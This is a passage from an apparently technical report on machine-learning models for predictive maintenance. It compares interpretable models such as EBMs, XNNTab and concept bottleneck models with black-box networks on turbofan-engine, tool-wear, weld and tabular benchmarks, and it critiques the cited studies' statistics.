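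Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. For each digit, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter, and keeping only a few patterns reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Many of the patterns were recognisable when displayed as images. Two of the four strongest patterns in favour of a 5 detected its horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the other two detected its lower part. For trousers, the most important pattern detected the gap between the legs. When the researchers retrained a network, the strongest patterns had a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs, where 1 means identical.

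The patterns also showed that networks trained without added noise had learned to use pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely appear. From this, the researchers designed, without running the network, changes to the edge pixels that caused wrong answers. Adding random noise to the training images made the patterns look more like digits. Researchers may therefore need to adjust the training before the patterns are readable.

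Pearce and colleagues also tested their method on a task whose correct explanation they knew in advance. The network had to output "true" if an image resembled either a certain picture of a 1 or that picture with light and dark reversed. One pattern was much stronger than the others, and it computed this similarity. Other researchers had worked out the rule from an ordinary network, but they needed the training images and a hint. Pearce and colleagues needed only the weights, although they had to train their own bilinear network because their method does not work on the original one.

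Bilinear layers appear to perform only slightly worse than common alternatives, but the direct comparisons are for language models. Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on children's stories with each of three kinds of layer. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss (lower is better) was 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with a similar layer that uses ReLU and 1.321 with SwiGLU, a layer common in current language models. When each model had the same training time instead, the losses were almost equal. Converting an existing language model with 1.1 billion parameters to bilinear layers and briefly training it further left its loss about 0.05 higher than before.

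Pearce and colleagues did not test bilinear layers on sensor tables, where they might be harder to read. Every pixel in an image has the same units and a position, so a person can look at a pattern and recognise a stroke. A pattern over 21 sensors would be a list of 21 weights on temperatures, pressures and speeds. The patterns would also depend on the units. If an engineer rescaled the temperature readings and adjusted the weights to keep every prediction the same, the eigenvectors would still change, including their entries for other sensors. The engineer would first have to put the sensors on a common scale, and the choice of scale would affect the patterns.

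A network with one bilinear layer also cannot represent interactions among three or more inputs, so it would fail on the odd-number alarm, as an EBM with pair terms would. Stacking layers removes this limit but makes the network harder to read. The method needs a meaningful output to explain, such as "this is a 5" or a forecast of remaining useful life, and the outputs of middle layers are not meaningful in this way. For their language models, Pearce and colleagues had to use a separate tool, the sparse autoencoder, to find meaningful features.

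### Sparse autoencoders and tables

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of features from a larger set, called a dictionary. It is trained to reproduce the activations as closely as possible while a penalty keeps most features at zero. If each feature represents one thing, a person can read a few active features instead of a layer of polysemantic neurons. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have extracted millions of features from language models this way, and that many are more specific than single neurons. They also warn that the results depend on the starting weights and the strength of the penalty, and that features may duplicate or absorb one another.

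Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, applied the idea to MLPs for tables of data, the same form in which a maintenance model usually receives its readings. Their model, XNNTab, has four training steps:

1. Train an ordinary MLP.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the MLP's last hidden layer.
3. Retrain the MLP's output weights so that they work with the autoencoder's version of the activations.
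4. Multiply the autoencoder's output weights by the MLP's output weights. Both are linear, so the result is a single table with one weight for each dictionary feature and class.

The prediction is then a linear function of the dictionary features. To interpret a feature, the researchers collect the training cases that activate it most strongly and use a program to find a short if-then rule for them. In a spam detector, for example, one feature's rule is that the email has many exclamation marks and dollar signs and a run of more than 42 capital letters.

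Elhadri and colleagues compared XNNTab with other models on seven public datasets. They measured performance by macro F1, which gives each class a score based on missed cases and false alarms, then averages the scores so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1. XGBoost is a black-box model made of many boosted trees, and logistic regression is a linear model for predicting classes.

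| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | MLP | XNNTab | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.751 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.693 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| Forest type | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.632 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
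| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

XNNTab performed about as well as the MLP on every dataset, so adding the autoencoder barely reduced performance. It beat both readable models on six datasets and matched logistic regression on credit risk. XGBoost outperformed it on six, by 0.064 on forest type and by 0.02 or less on the other five. None of the datasets records machine failures. The gesture data, which describe body movements, are probably the closest to sensor readings, and XNNTab had its largest lead over the decision tree on that dataset.

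These comparisons show that an MLP can become more readable without losing accuracy. They don't show that an MLP is worth using instead of a good glass-box model, because they leave out the EBM, a stronger readable model than logistic regression or a single decision tree.

XNNTab's readability is also debatable. Elhadri and colleagues call it fully interpretable, and its rules are short, averaging about two conditions, but a person can have to read many of them to understand one prediction. An average of 32 features are active for each gesture prediction and 115 for each forest-type prediction. The average for spam is only 3.3, because the spam model's MLP has just five units in its last hidden layer.

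The rules also only partly describe the features. The researchers required each rule to have no false matches in the training data, so a rule usually misses many of the cases that activate its feature. The rule about exclamation marks and capital letters covers 332 (40%) of the 833 emails that strongly activate its feature. For the other 501, a person can see exactly how much the feature contributed but has no description of what it detected. The model also uses some features that have no rule.

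Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the rules as post hoc. In a maintenance model, a rule might label a feature "hot and vibrating" even though the feature is also active for some cool, steady machines. An engineer who trusted the rule would look for heat damage that isn't there. An EBM's temperature curve does not have this problem, because its input is the temperature reading itself.

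## Why have accurate predictive-maintenance models often been black boxes?

Maintenance engineers had readable models long before they had neural networks. Researchers have since moved towards networks, mostly because they made smaller errors on a few public datasets. Part of that advantage comes from how networks handle long sensor recordings, but a simpler method can sometimes match them if an engineer summarises the recordings well.

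### Thresholds, wear models and health indicators

The simplest readable model is an alarm threshold, which triggers an inspection when a reading passes a limit. Anyone can check it, but it uses only one sensor at a time and doesn't predict how long the part will last.

A physical model starts from equations for the machine. Hamilton and Ali (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, describe parity equations, whose result is zero when the machine is healthy. For a pipe, the equation could be the flow in minus the flow out, and a leak would make the result positive. Such models need few recorded failures, and their parameters have physical meanings, such as stiffness or leakage. But writing the equations requires detailed knowledge of the machine, and the equations for one machine may not fit another.

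Statistical models often work with a health indicator, a single number for the condition of a part, and extrapolate it to a failure limit. Suppose the vibration of a bearing, in mm/s, is 2e^(0.01t) after t cycles, and the bearing fails at 8 mm/s. The vibration will reach that limit at ln(4)/0.01, or about 139 cycles, so at cycle 100 the bearing has about 39 cycles left. An engineer can check every step, but the forecast depends on the assumed curve. If the vibration instead grew in a straight line from cycle 100, at its rate at that point, the bearing would last about another 47 cycles.

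In *Multi-Sensor Prognostics using an Unsupervised Health Index based on LSTM Encoder-Decoder*, Malhotra, TV and colleagues (2016) objected that wear often doesn't follow a predefined curve. They used a neural network to build a health indicator from many sensors without assuming one. This removed a doubtful assumption, but it also removed the formula that an engineer could check.

### NASA's simulated engines

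Operators usually repair a machine before it fails, so few recordings show a machine running to failure. NASA simulated some for its C-MAPSS dataset (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation), which covers turbofan engines, the kind that power airliners. Each operating cycle has readings from 21 sensors, mainly temperatures, pressures and rotation speeds, and three operating settings (altitude, Mach number and throttle position). The training recordings continue until the engine fails, but the test recordings stop earlier, and a model has to predict how many cycles remain before failure.

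Rezazadeh, Lamanna and colleagues (2026), in *Degradation mode identification and remaining useful life prediction*, list the four subsets:

| Subset | Flight conditions | Kinds of fault | Training engines | Test engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| FD002 | 6 | 1 | 260 | 259 |
| FD003 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| FD004 | 6 | 2 | 249 | 248 |

FD002 and FD004 are harder because the same reading can be normal in one flight condition and a sign of wear in another.

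Researchers usually cap the remaining useful life (RUL) because sensor readings from a healthy engine don't show whether it has 200 or 300 cycles left. Rezazadeh and colleagues treated every life above 125 cycles as 125. Galchar, Goel and Kanu (2026), in *Remaining Useful Life Estimation for Turbofan Engines*, used a cap of 130. The cap can change the error even when the forecast stays the same. If an engine has 145 cycles left and the forecast is 120, the error is 25 cycles without a cap. If the researchers also cap the test engines, the error is 10 cycles with a cap of 130 and 5 with a cap of 125.

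### How the published error fell

Early neural networks for this task were MLPs. Researchers fed the network all the readings from a window of the recording, such as the last 30 cycles, as a single list. A jump in temperature at cycle 10 of the window passes through different weights from the same jump at cycle 20, so the MLP has to learn the pattern separately for each position. Babu, Zhao and Li (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Regression Approach*, argued that this structure prevents an MLP from learning useful features automatically. They proposed a convolutional network, which slides one small set of weights along the window and can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs.

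Recurrent networks followed. The most common kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), processes the cycles in order and updates a small memory after each one. Later networks added attention, which calculates how much weight to give each part of the recording.

The following errors are all for FD001. The first three appear in *Attention Sequence to Sequence Model for Machine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2020), the fourth in *Learning representations with end-to-end models for improved remaining useful life prognostics* (2021), and the last two in *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (2026).

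| Network | RMSE (cycles) |
|---|---|
| Early convolutional network | 18.45 |
| LSTM published by Zheng and others in 2017 | 16.14 |
| Convolutional network followed by an LSTM | 14.4 |
| Convolutional network working at several time scales | 11.44 |
| LSTM with attention | 12.10 |
| Convolutional transformer | 11.12 |

The error fell by about 40% from the first network to the last, but the type of network accounts for only part of this. Published errors for convolutional networks on FD001 range from 11.44 to 18.91, and those for LSTMs without attention from 14.31 to 16.14. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and is not a neural network, has reached 11.59. The studies also differ in their caps, window lengths and choice of sensors.

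Small differences in RMSE mean little with only 100 test engines. If the errors are normally distributed, random variation in which engines are tested typically shifts an RMSE of 11 by about 0.8 cycles. Models tested on the same engines share some of that variation, but the difference between 11.12 and 11.44 is still too small to be a good reason to prefer one model.

The plain MLP does badly in these comparisons. *Remaining Useful Life Estimation Using Functional Data Analysis* (2019) compares models by NASA's score, which penalises late warnings more than early ones. A forecast that is d cycles too long adds e^(d/10) − 1 to the score, and one that is d cycles too short adds e^(d/13) − 1. A 20-cycle error therefore adds 6.4 points if the forecast is too long, which is the more dangerous mistake, and 3.7 if it is too short. On FD001, the MLP scored about 18,000, a convolutional network 1,300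 and an LSTM 340. Support vector regression, an older method that isn't a neural network, scored 1,400. The MLP's score may reflect only a few very bad forecasts, since a single forecast 98 cycles too long adds 18,000 points.

The best score in that comparison, 200, came from another MLP, which takes each sensor's readings as a curve instead of a list of separate numbers. The form of the input seems to have mattered at least as much as the type of layer.

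Newer networks still contain MLPs. Galchar and colleagues' convolutional network ends in two fully connected layers, which form an MLP and hold over 90% of its roughly 266,000 parameters. The convolutional layers give an engineer more to interpret, and the MLP remains hard to interpret for the same reasons as before.

### Long recordings and hand-made features

A window of 30 cycles from 21 sensors contains 630 readings, which can form 198,135 pairs. An EBM could learn a curve for every reading, but few engineers would have a view on how the temperature 17 cycles ago should affect the prediction. Readings from neighbouring cycles are also nearly equal, which causes the same problem in both linear models and EBMs as the pump's two matching vibration sensors.

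Engineers can avoid this by summarising each sensor's readings, for example by their average and trend, but that takes time and some knowledge of the machine. Deep networks are meant to make this step unnecessary. *Remaining useful life estimation in prognostics using deep convolution neural networks* (2018), for example, lists as a highlight that its method requires no prior expertise in prognostics or signal processing.

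Galchar and colleagues' comparison helps show how much hand-made features can achieve. They gave some models the raw readings from a 30-cycle window. For others, they summarized each sensor's readings in that window with five features: the mean, standard deviation, last value, change from first to last, and slope. Ridge regression is a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and the polynomial version adds the square of every feature and the product of every pair.

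| Model | Inputs | RMSE on FD001 | RMSE on FD003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Raw readings | 16.63 | 17.98 |
| Ridge regression | Hand-made features | Not reported | 17.49 |
| Polynomial ridge regression | Hand-made features | Not reported | 16.60 |
| XGBoost | Hand-made features | Not reported | 13.36 |
| Convolutional network | Raw readings | 16.97 | 15.68 |
| LSTM | Raw readings | 14.93 | 14.20 |

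On FD001, the linear model was slightly more accurate than the convolutional network and within half a cycle of the LSTM from 2017. On FD003, XGBoost with hand-made features beat both networks, so the LSTM had the lowest RMSE only among the models that used raw readings. Galchar and colleagues omit this qualification when they write in their discussion that the LSTM had the lowest RMSE on both subsets.

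The features alone closed about 13% of the gap between ridge regression and the LSTM on FD003, and adding their squares and products raised this to 36%. XGBoost closed the whole gap with the same features, so most of the improvement came from its ability to represent curves and interactions. The features therefore removed the need for a deep network, but the model that replaced it was still a black box, because XGBoost adds up as many as 500 trees. The polynomial model, with 2,925 terms, isn't readable in practice either. Galchar and colleagues did not fit a GAM, which would have shown how much of the improvement required interactions.

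These results come from one random seed and one split of the training engines, so XGBoost's lead of 0.85 cycles over the LSTM could be chance. Both kinds of ridge regression used the same penalty.

Galchar and colleagues also tested whether the LSTM uses the history in the window. Removing five cycles raised its error by 48% on FD003 but only 7% on FD001. However, they had trained the network on 30-cycle windows and did not retrain it, so the unfamiliar input length may explain some of the increase.

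The best evidence that networks can learn useful features comes from the subsets with six flight conditions. *Learning representations with end-to-end models* describes an LSTM with a small MLP in front of it to process the readings. The MLP lowered the error only from 14.31 to 13.26 on FD001, but from 17.44 to 12.49 on FD002. An engineer could make some of the same correction by hand. Rezazadeh and colleagues, for example, sorted the cycles by flight condition and scaled the readings separately for each.

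Many designers of deep networks still build features themselves. The LSTM in *A recurrent neural network approach for remaining useful life prediction* (2021) takes constructed trend features as input. Rezazadeh and colleagues gave their network each reading's raw value, its deviation from the engine's first five cycles, its change since the previous cycle, and the change in that deviation. They report that the three derived features account for over 82% of the network's total feature importance.

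That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of four equally important versions would account for 75%. Two of the three also appear to be the same number, because the engine's baseline b cancels out:

(xₜ − b) − (xₜ₋₁ − b) = xₜ − xₜ₋₁

The researchers measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values within the window. Shuffling does little to a raw reading that barely changes over 30 cycles, even if its level is informative.

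### Combined signals and rare failures

A combination of sensor readings can be alarming even when no single reading is. Gama, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied the compressed-air unit of one train on the Porto metro in *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events*. Their six months of data came from eight analogue and eight on-off sensors and included only a few failures, caused by air and oil leaks.

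This was too few to teach a model to tell failing units from healthy ones, so the researchers trained an LSTM autoencoder on normal data and raised alarms on the same principle that Farea and colleagues used for the Ford trucks. The autoencoder detected every reported failure that took the train out of service. It also flagged many other periods of unusual behaviour that did not take the train out of service.

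Gama and colleagues say that people find these alarms hard to understand because they result from a nonlinear combination of sensor data, so they fitted if-then rules that predict the autoencoder's error. In the three failures they examined, one or two conditions were enough to identify the cause. The rule for a faulty valve had a single condition on one pressure signal.

The short rules alone would have missed all three failures, so they could not have replaced the network. They predicted errors of only 1.5 to 1.6 for these failures, below the alarm threshold of 2.57. The study does not report whether rules designed to detect failures directly would have done better.

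Engineers train models on healthy data because failures are rare, but those models don't have to be neural networks. A parity equation or a normal range for each sensor doesn't need recorded failures either. Scarce data can even be a reason to avoid large networks. Galchar and colleagues found that a deeper convolutional network was less accurate, which they attribute to having only 100 training engines. Their LSTM had about a fortieth as many parameters as their convolutional network and was more accurate.

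### What researchers publish and what suppliers sell

Researchers get little credit for making a model readable. *Temporal convolutional and fusional transformer model with Bi-LSTM encoder-decoder* (2025) ranks its model against earlier networks by average RMSE, so a readable model with a slightly larger error would rank lower. *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework* notes that few studies report even two other common accuracy measures alongside RMSE.

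Ranking by RMSE can also hide differences that matter for safety. In Galchar and colleagues' comparison on FD001, the convolutional network had a larger RMSE than the LSTM and the linear model but the best NASA score, because it made fewer heavily penalized late forecasts. In Rezazadeh and colleagues' results, 12 engines close to failure had an average error of 2.28 cycles, while 11 engines that were mostly far from failure had an average error of 15.68. The 12 engines contributed only about 3% of the total absolute error on the 100 test engines, so a model could become much worse at forecasting imminent failures with little change in its ranking.

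These rankings show what researchers compete on, but not why they chose networks. Cummins and colleagues offer a possible reason in their survey of 102 papers on explainable maintenance, which found post-hoc explanations slightly more common than interpretable models. They suggest that researchers wanted the high performance of complex networks and then needed a separate method to explain them. Post-hoc explanations were more common for prognosis, and interpretable models were more common for diagnosis. The survey covers only papers that offer some explanation or interpretation, so it doesn't measure how common unexplained black boxes are.

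Hamilton and Ali's broader survey covers 3,495 studies from 2020 to 2025, most of which used data-driven methods. Only 74 used the Kalman filter (a standard physics-based method), 13 explicitly mentioned Bayesian networks, and five used fault trees. Hamilton and Ali say data-driven methods are generally more accurate than expert rules, which tend to give many false alarms.

The survey's counts don't give the share of black boxes. The data-driven category includes linear regression, and many of its studies also use unreported expert knowledge. A language model sorted the studies using their titles and abstracts, so some are probably in the wrong category. The survey also counts research papers, not models used in factories, which may still rely on thresholds.

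Commercial secrecy could be another cause, but there is little evidence for it. Hamilton and Ali report that few organisations have all the necessary skills in-house, so they commonly rely on consultants and service providers. A provider could keep its model secret, but the survey does not measure how often this happens. Secrecy cannot explain why the published C-MAPSS networks are hard to interpret, since their designs are public.

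### Predicting the fault first

A concept bottleneck model falls between a black box and a fully readable model. It first predicts a few named facts, called concepts, and then calculates its answer from them. Forest, Rombach and Fink (2024), in *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied this kind of model to N-CMAPSS, a newer dataset of simulated engines under real flight conditions. Errors on N-CMAPSS are not comparable with those on C-MAPSS.

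The concepts are whether each of four components has degraded: the fan, the high-pressure compressor, the high-pressure turbine and the low-pressure turbine. A convolutional network predicts these concepts from a window of sensor readings and flight conditions, and a linear layer uses them to calculate the remaining useful life (RUL). In the main test, each engine had one kind of fault.

| Model | RMSE (cycles) |
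|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 6.79 |
| Convolutional network that also names the fault | 6.27 |
| Bottleneck of yes-or-no concepts | 12.50 |
| Bottleneck of concepts between 0 and 1 | 8.08 |
| Bottleneck of concepts and extra unnamed units | 6.65 |
| Concept embedding model | 6.15 |

The yes-or-no version is the easiest to read, but its error was almost twice that of the ordinary network. Four yes-or-no answers have only 16 combinations, so the model can give at most 16 different forecasts and cannot count down cycle by cycle.

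The concept embedding model avoids this limit by representing each concept as 16 numbers instead of one. It learns one set of numbers for "degraded" and another for "healthy", and mixes them according to the probability that the component has degraded. Forest and colleagues class this model as interpretable and conclude that it performs as well as black boxes.

That conclusion is too generous, because an engineer can see which component the embedding model identifies as degraded, but not how the model arrives at 40 cycles rather than 60. When the model was trained with the fan as its only concept, it still made accurate forecasts for an engine with a healthy fan and a worn turbine, so the information about remaining life must have passed through the unnamed numbers. The model's advantage over the ordinary network is also small, and rescaling the inputs raised its error to 6.70.

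A concept can also come to represent something other than what it is named after. In the version with concepts between 0 and 1, again trained with only the fan concept, that concept rose steadily towards 0.5 as the turbine wore out. The model was using it to track the engine's remaining life, so a mechanic who trusted the label would have inspected a healthy fan.

If the model flags turbine wear and a mechanic confirms it, the operator can set that named concept to 1 and get a new forecast. In simulations, these corrections lowered the embedding model's error from 6.15 to 5.96 cycles, mainly by shortening forecasts that were too long. They raised the error of both bottleneck models that use only named concepts.

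The embedding model did worse when an engine had two faults at once. In a second test, some engines had wear in both turbines, and the model recognised both faults in only 21% of those samples. It usually reported just one, so a mechanic relying on it could repair one turbine and leave the other worn.

Training also requires a record of which components had degraded and when. The simulation provides this, but a real operator would have to get it from inspections. Forest and colleagues suggest recording the faulty component after each failure. This would produce few examples if failures are rare.

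## How much accuracy does a glass-box model give up?

Making a network base its forecast on four yes-or-no concepts almost doubled its error, but an explainable boosting machine (EBM) usually loses much less accuracy. In tests on simulated engines, cutting tools and welds, the EBM's typical error ranged from 3% below to 4% above that of the best black box. These tests were small, however, and measured average error without counting missed failures separately.

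### Five models on the same engines

In *Performance of Explainable AI Methods in Asset Failure Prediction*, Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues (2022) trained five models on FD003, one of the C-MAPSS subsets. Its 100 training engines ran for over 24,000 cycles in total. The researchers capped the remaining useful life (RUL) at 130 cycles. They assumed every engine was healthy for its first 50 cycles, scaled its later readings against that period, and dropped those 50 cycles. They tuned every model by grid search, which tries every combination of the listed settings. They tested each model only on engines it had not been trained on.

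| Model | RMSE (cycles) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 14.8 | 0.878 |
| Random forest | 15.0 | 0.867 |
| Support vector machine | 15.1 | 0.884 |
| MLP | 15.1 | 0.887 |
| EBM | 15.4 | 0.862 |

R² is the share of the variation in remaining life that a model accounts for. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0.

The EBM's error was 0.6 cycles larger than XGBoost's and 0.3 cycles larger than the MLP's. If each of the 100 engines counts as one independent test, an RMSE of 15 cycles would typically vary by about one cycle depending on which engines were chosen. Testing all the models on the same engines removes some of that variation from the comparison, but Jakubowski and colleagues did not check whether the differences were statistically significant.

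The models rank differently by R², with the MLP first and XGBoost third. On a single test set, both measures would give the same order, because they depend only on the squared errors. The figures may be averages over several test sets, which can change the order. Either way, they give little reason to rank the five models.

The study leaves two gaps that matter for maintenance. Each forecast used the readings from one cycle and the engine's healthy baseline, so the results do not show how an EBM compares with an LSTM that uses the whole recording. The RMSE combines errors for healthy and failing engines. In roughly a third of the cases the correct answer was the cap of 130, and a model could predict those cases well but still give late warnings for engines about to fail.

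The models' forecasts were more alike than the explanations for them. Jakubowski and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to the four black boxes and compared the results with the EBM's contributions on ten engines. The importance of each sensor depended on the model and the explanation method. The EBM's contributions also fluctuated more than the SHAP values as an engine wore out. Because an EBM's contributions are exact, those fluctuations come from the model itself and are a reason to check its curves for jumps.

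### Cutting tools and spot welds

A test on real machinery gave a similar result. Researchers turned steel bars on a lathe with 30 cutting tools and measured the wear on each tool under a microscope after every bar. They considered a tool worn out at 300 micrometres (µm) of wear. They trained an EBM on 24 of the tools, tested it on the other six, and compared it with a neural network they had developed earlier on the same 24. The table shows RMSE, converted from their mean squared errors.

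| Test tool | EBM error (µm) | Neural network error (µm) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 28 | 14 |
| 24 | 40 | 14 |
| 26 | 30 | 49 |
| 27 | 24 | 19 |
| 28 | 10 | 10 |
| 29 | 28 | 33 |

The average R² was 0.90 for the EBM and 0.92 for the network. Each model had the smaller error on three of the six tools, though the EBM's lead on tool 28 was tiny. The network's average squared error was lower by 56, but the standard error of that difference was almost 400, so six tools are too few to tell which model is better.

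Some large errors don't show up in the averages. On tools 23 and 24, the EBM's predictions stopped following the actual wear from the middle of each tool's life onwards, which is when an operator has to decide whether to replace it. The network made the largest error of all, on tool 26. An operator would want to know why each model failed on those tools before trusting either one near the limit.

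Unlike the network, the EBM did not need a preliminary step to select its inputs. It also found no interactions worth including, so a plain generalized additive model (GAM) was enough in this case.

A study of spot welding compared the models more carefully, although it predicted weld quality rather than machine failure. The researchers made 242 welds with different combinations of current, welding time and electrode force, and pulled each one apart to measure its strength. They used nested cross-validation, choosing each model's settings on one part of the data and measuring its error on another. The EBM had the lowest mean squared error of nine models, 0.031, followed by a boosted-tree model at 0.033. The researchers also used the models to identify welds below the required strength. A deep network misclassified 6.6% of the welds and the EBM 7.0%, a difference of about one weld.

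Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers also estimated a 67% probability that the EBM and the boosted trees differ too little in squared error to matter in practice. But three inputs can form only three pairs and one group of three, so the EBM had very few interactions to miss. A machine with 21 sensors could be much less favourable to an EBM.

### An EBM for the truck alarm

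The transformer that flagged the Ford trucks now has a readable counterpart. Farea, Mumcuoğlu and Ünel (2025), in *An Explainable AI approach for detecting failures in air pressure systems*, trained an EBM to tell 30 trucks with air-pressure failures from 110 healthy ones. They report an accuracy of 91.4%, a false-alarm rate of roughly 5% and an F1 score of 0.80. For a single class, such as the failing trucks, the F1 score is

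F1 = 2 × detected / (2 × detected + missed + false alarms)

If the EBM's figures cover all 140 trucks, they are consistent with 24 detected failures, six missed failures and six false alarms. The transformer detected 25 of 30 failing trucks but raised 11 false alarms among only 77 healthy ones, for an F1 of 0.76. In the imagined fleet of 1,000 trucks, the EBM would produce about 54 false warnings, compared with the transformer's 141, and about as many correct ones as the transformer.

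This comparison suggests that an operator with 30 recorded failures should try a readable model before assuming a transformer is necessary. It does not show that readable models are better at the task, because the EBM learned from examples of failing trucks while the transformer learned only from healthy ones, and the two studies used different numbers of healthy trucks. A black box trained on the same labelled trucks might do better than either.

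### Counting missed failures separately

In *Predictive maintenance in aircraft engine maintenance using the C-MAPSS dataset*, Özcan (2026) tested 13 models on predicting whether an engine would fail within the next 30 cycles. He kept each engine's cycles together while tuning the models and used NASA's separate test engines for the final results. The GRU in the table is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM but simpler, and LightGBM and CatBoost are boosted-tree models like XGBoost.

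| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Share of near-failure cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.968 | 0.83 | 86% |
| CatBoost | 0.971 | 0.85 | 89% |
| LightGBM | 0.972 | 0.86 | 89% |
| GRU | 0.975 | 0.94 | 96% |
| LSTM | 0.981 | 0.92 | 94% |

LightGBM's accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points below the GRU's, but it missed 11% of near-failure cases, compared with 4% for the GRU. Most cases are healthy, so missing near-failures has little effect on accuracy. The LSTM had the highest accuracy but missed more near-failcases than the GRU. Each case is one cycle of one engine, so a model that misses an engine 28 cycles before failure may still catch it a few cycles later. The share of engines that fail without warning could therefore be much smaller than the share of near-failure cases missed.

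Özcan included logistic regression and a single decision tree as readable models, but no GAM or EBM. Logistic regression was in a group of models with macro F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.80, well below the GRU's 0.94. Part of that gap may come from the inputs, because the GRU and LSTM can use an engine's earlier cycles, while the other models apparently received only the current cycle's 24 readings and settings. An engineer could also give logistic regression each sensor's trend, as Galchar and colleagues did for their linear model of remaining life.

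The results also need checking. The GRU's accuracy, the share of its warnings that were correct (90%) and the share of near-failures it detected are consistent only if about 17% of the test cases were close to failure. The same calculation for the LSTM gives about 10%, although both networks should have been tested on the same cases.

Özcan describes the advantage of the best models as statistically significant, but the significance tests covered only six weaker models and left out both recurrent networks. The tests also compared only four scores per model, so the Wilcoxon test that Özcan used for pairs of models cannot give a p-value below 0.125, even if one model wins all four comparisons. The usual threshold is 0.05. The GRU's lead over logistic regression is large enough to take seriously, but these tests do not confirm it.

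### Results on tables from other fields

Comparisons on ordinary tables of data are larger and better designed than those on data from machines. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, reviewed 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks. They ran 16 models, including the EBM, on these datasets and tried up to 201 settings for each tunable model. They also tested ensembles that combine predictions from several versions of the same model.

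With tuning and ensembling, the four leading models were two neural networks, TabM and RealMLP, and two boosted-tree models, LightGBM and CatBoost. None is a glass box. The ranking uses Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which reflect how often one model beats another but not by how much. A lead of 400 points means an expected win in 91% of comparisons, but each win could be by only a thousandth in accuracy.

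Without ensembling, CatBoost would have beaten the three models that finished ahead of it. EBMs can be ensembled and remain readable in principle, because the average of several EBM forecasts in cycles is still a sum of curves and pair terms. But the individual EBMs may select different pairs, so the combined model can have many more graphs to inspect.

TabArena also leaves out the kinds of data most common in maintenance. Erickson and colleagues excluded datasets with dependence over time or several records from the same subject, and they did not cover survival analysis. According to *Position* (2026), only 13 of the 51 tasks require predicting a number, as RUL forecasting does.

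On small datasets, the strongest black box is now often a tabular foundation model. Jia and colleagues describe one of these, TabPFN, as a transformer trained only on artificial tables. Given a table of past cases and a new case, it predicts the new case's outcome without further training. Erickson and colleagues, two of whom had helped to develop TabPFN's second version, found that it beat related methods by a large margin on datasets within its limits of 10,000 training cases and 500 inputs. A later version accepts 50,000 cases and 2,000 inputs.

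Operators often have few recorded failures, so this kind of model is a serious competitor for maintenance prediction. It is also harder to interpret than an MLP, because it passes the whole table of past cases through a transformer for every prediction. The comparisons on engines, tools and welds did not include such a model, so they may understate how much accuracy a glass-box model gives up.

Jia and colleagues compared an EBM with TabPFN on datasets with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten inputs. They ranked six models on each dataset by squared error, with 1 as the best rank. The average rank was 1.63 for TabPFN, 2.37 for the EBM, 3.30 for XGBoost, 4.19 for linear regression and 4.78 for a single decision tree. The researchers helped the EBM by using TabPFN to choose its four interactions, which could involve three inputs instead of the usual two. Caruana, who helped develop the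 EBM, is one of the study's authors. The ranking still suggests that an EBM can beat XGBoost, a well-known black box, on small tables and that the choice among readable models matters a lot.

In Koike's tests on hourly bicycle rentals, the RMSE was 142 for linear regression, 100 for an EBM without pair terms and 49 for an EBM with them. The better of two black boxes, XGBoost and a deep network, reached 41. On California house prices, the EBM with pairs had a slightly lower error than both black boxes. Koike used default settings for the EBM and XGBoost, so tuning could change these results.

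The settings Koike used to make the EBM accurate on bicycle rentals also made it somewhat harder to read. They allowed five pairs for every input, so a reader might have to read 13 curves and 65 heat maps. Even then, the model's error was about 20% larger than that of the best black box. Tsang and colleagues had found that the interactions in bicycle rentals involve almost five inputs on average, which a pair term cannot represent. This fits the view of Seet and colleagues that GAMs lose accuracy where such high-order interactions dominate but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

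Other researchers dispute a general trade-off. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) write that people often choose black boxes because they assume these perform better, and they point to a new generation of GAMs. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a much older result by Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The lost predictive power may not matter for a spam filter, but in maintenance it could mean missing the rare failures that the operator most wants to catch.

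### Why a simple model may be among the best

There is a theoretical reason to expect small differences. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, starts from the observation that many standard algorithms perform about equally well on a vast number of datasets. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The *Rashomon set* contains every model of a given kind whose loss is close to the best:

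loss(model) ≤ loss(best model) + θ

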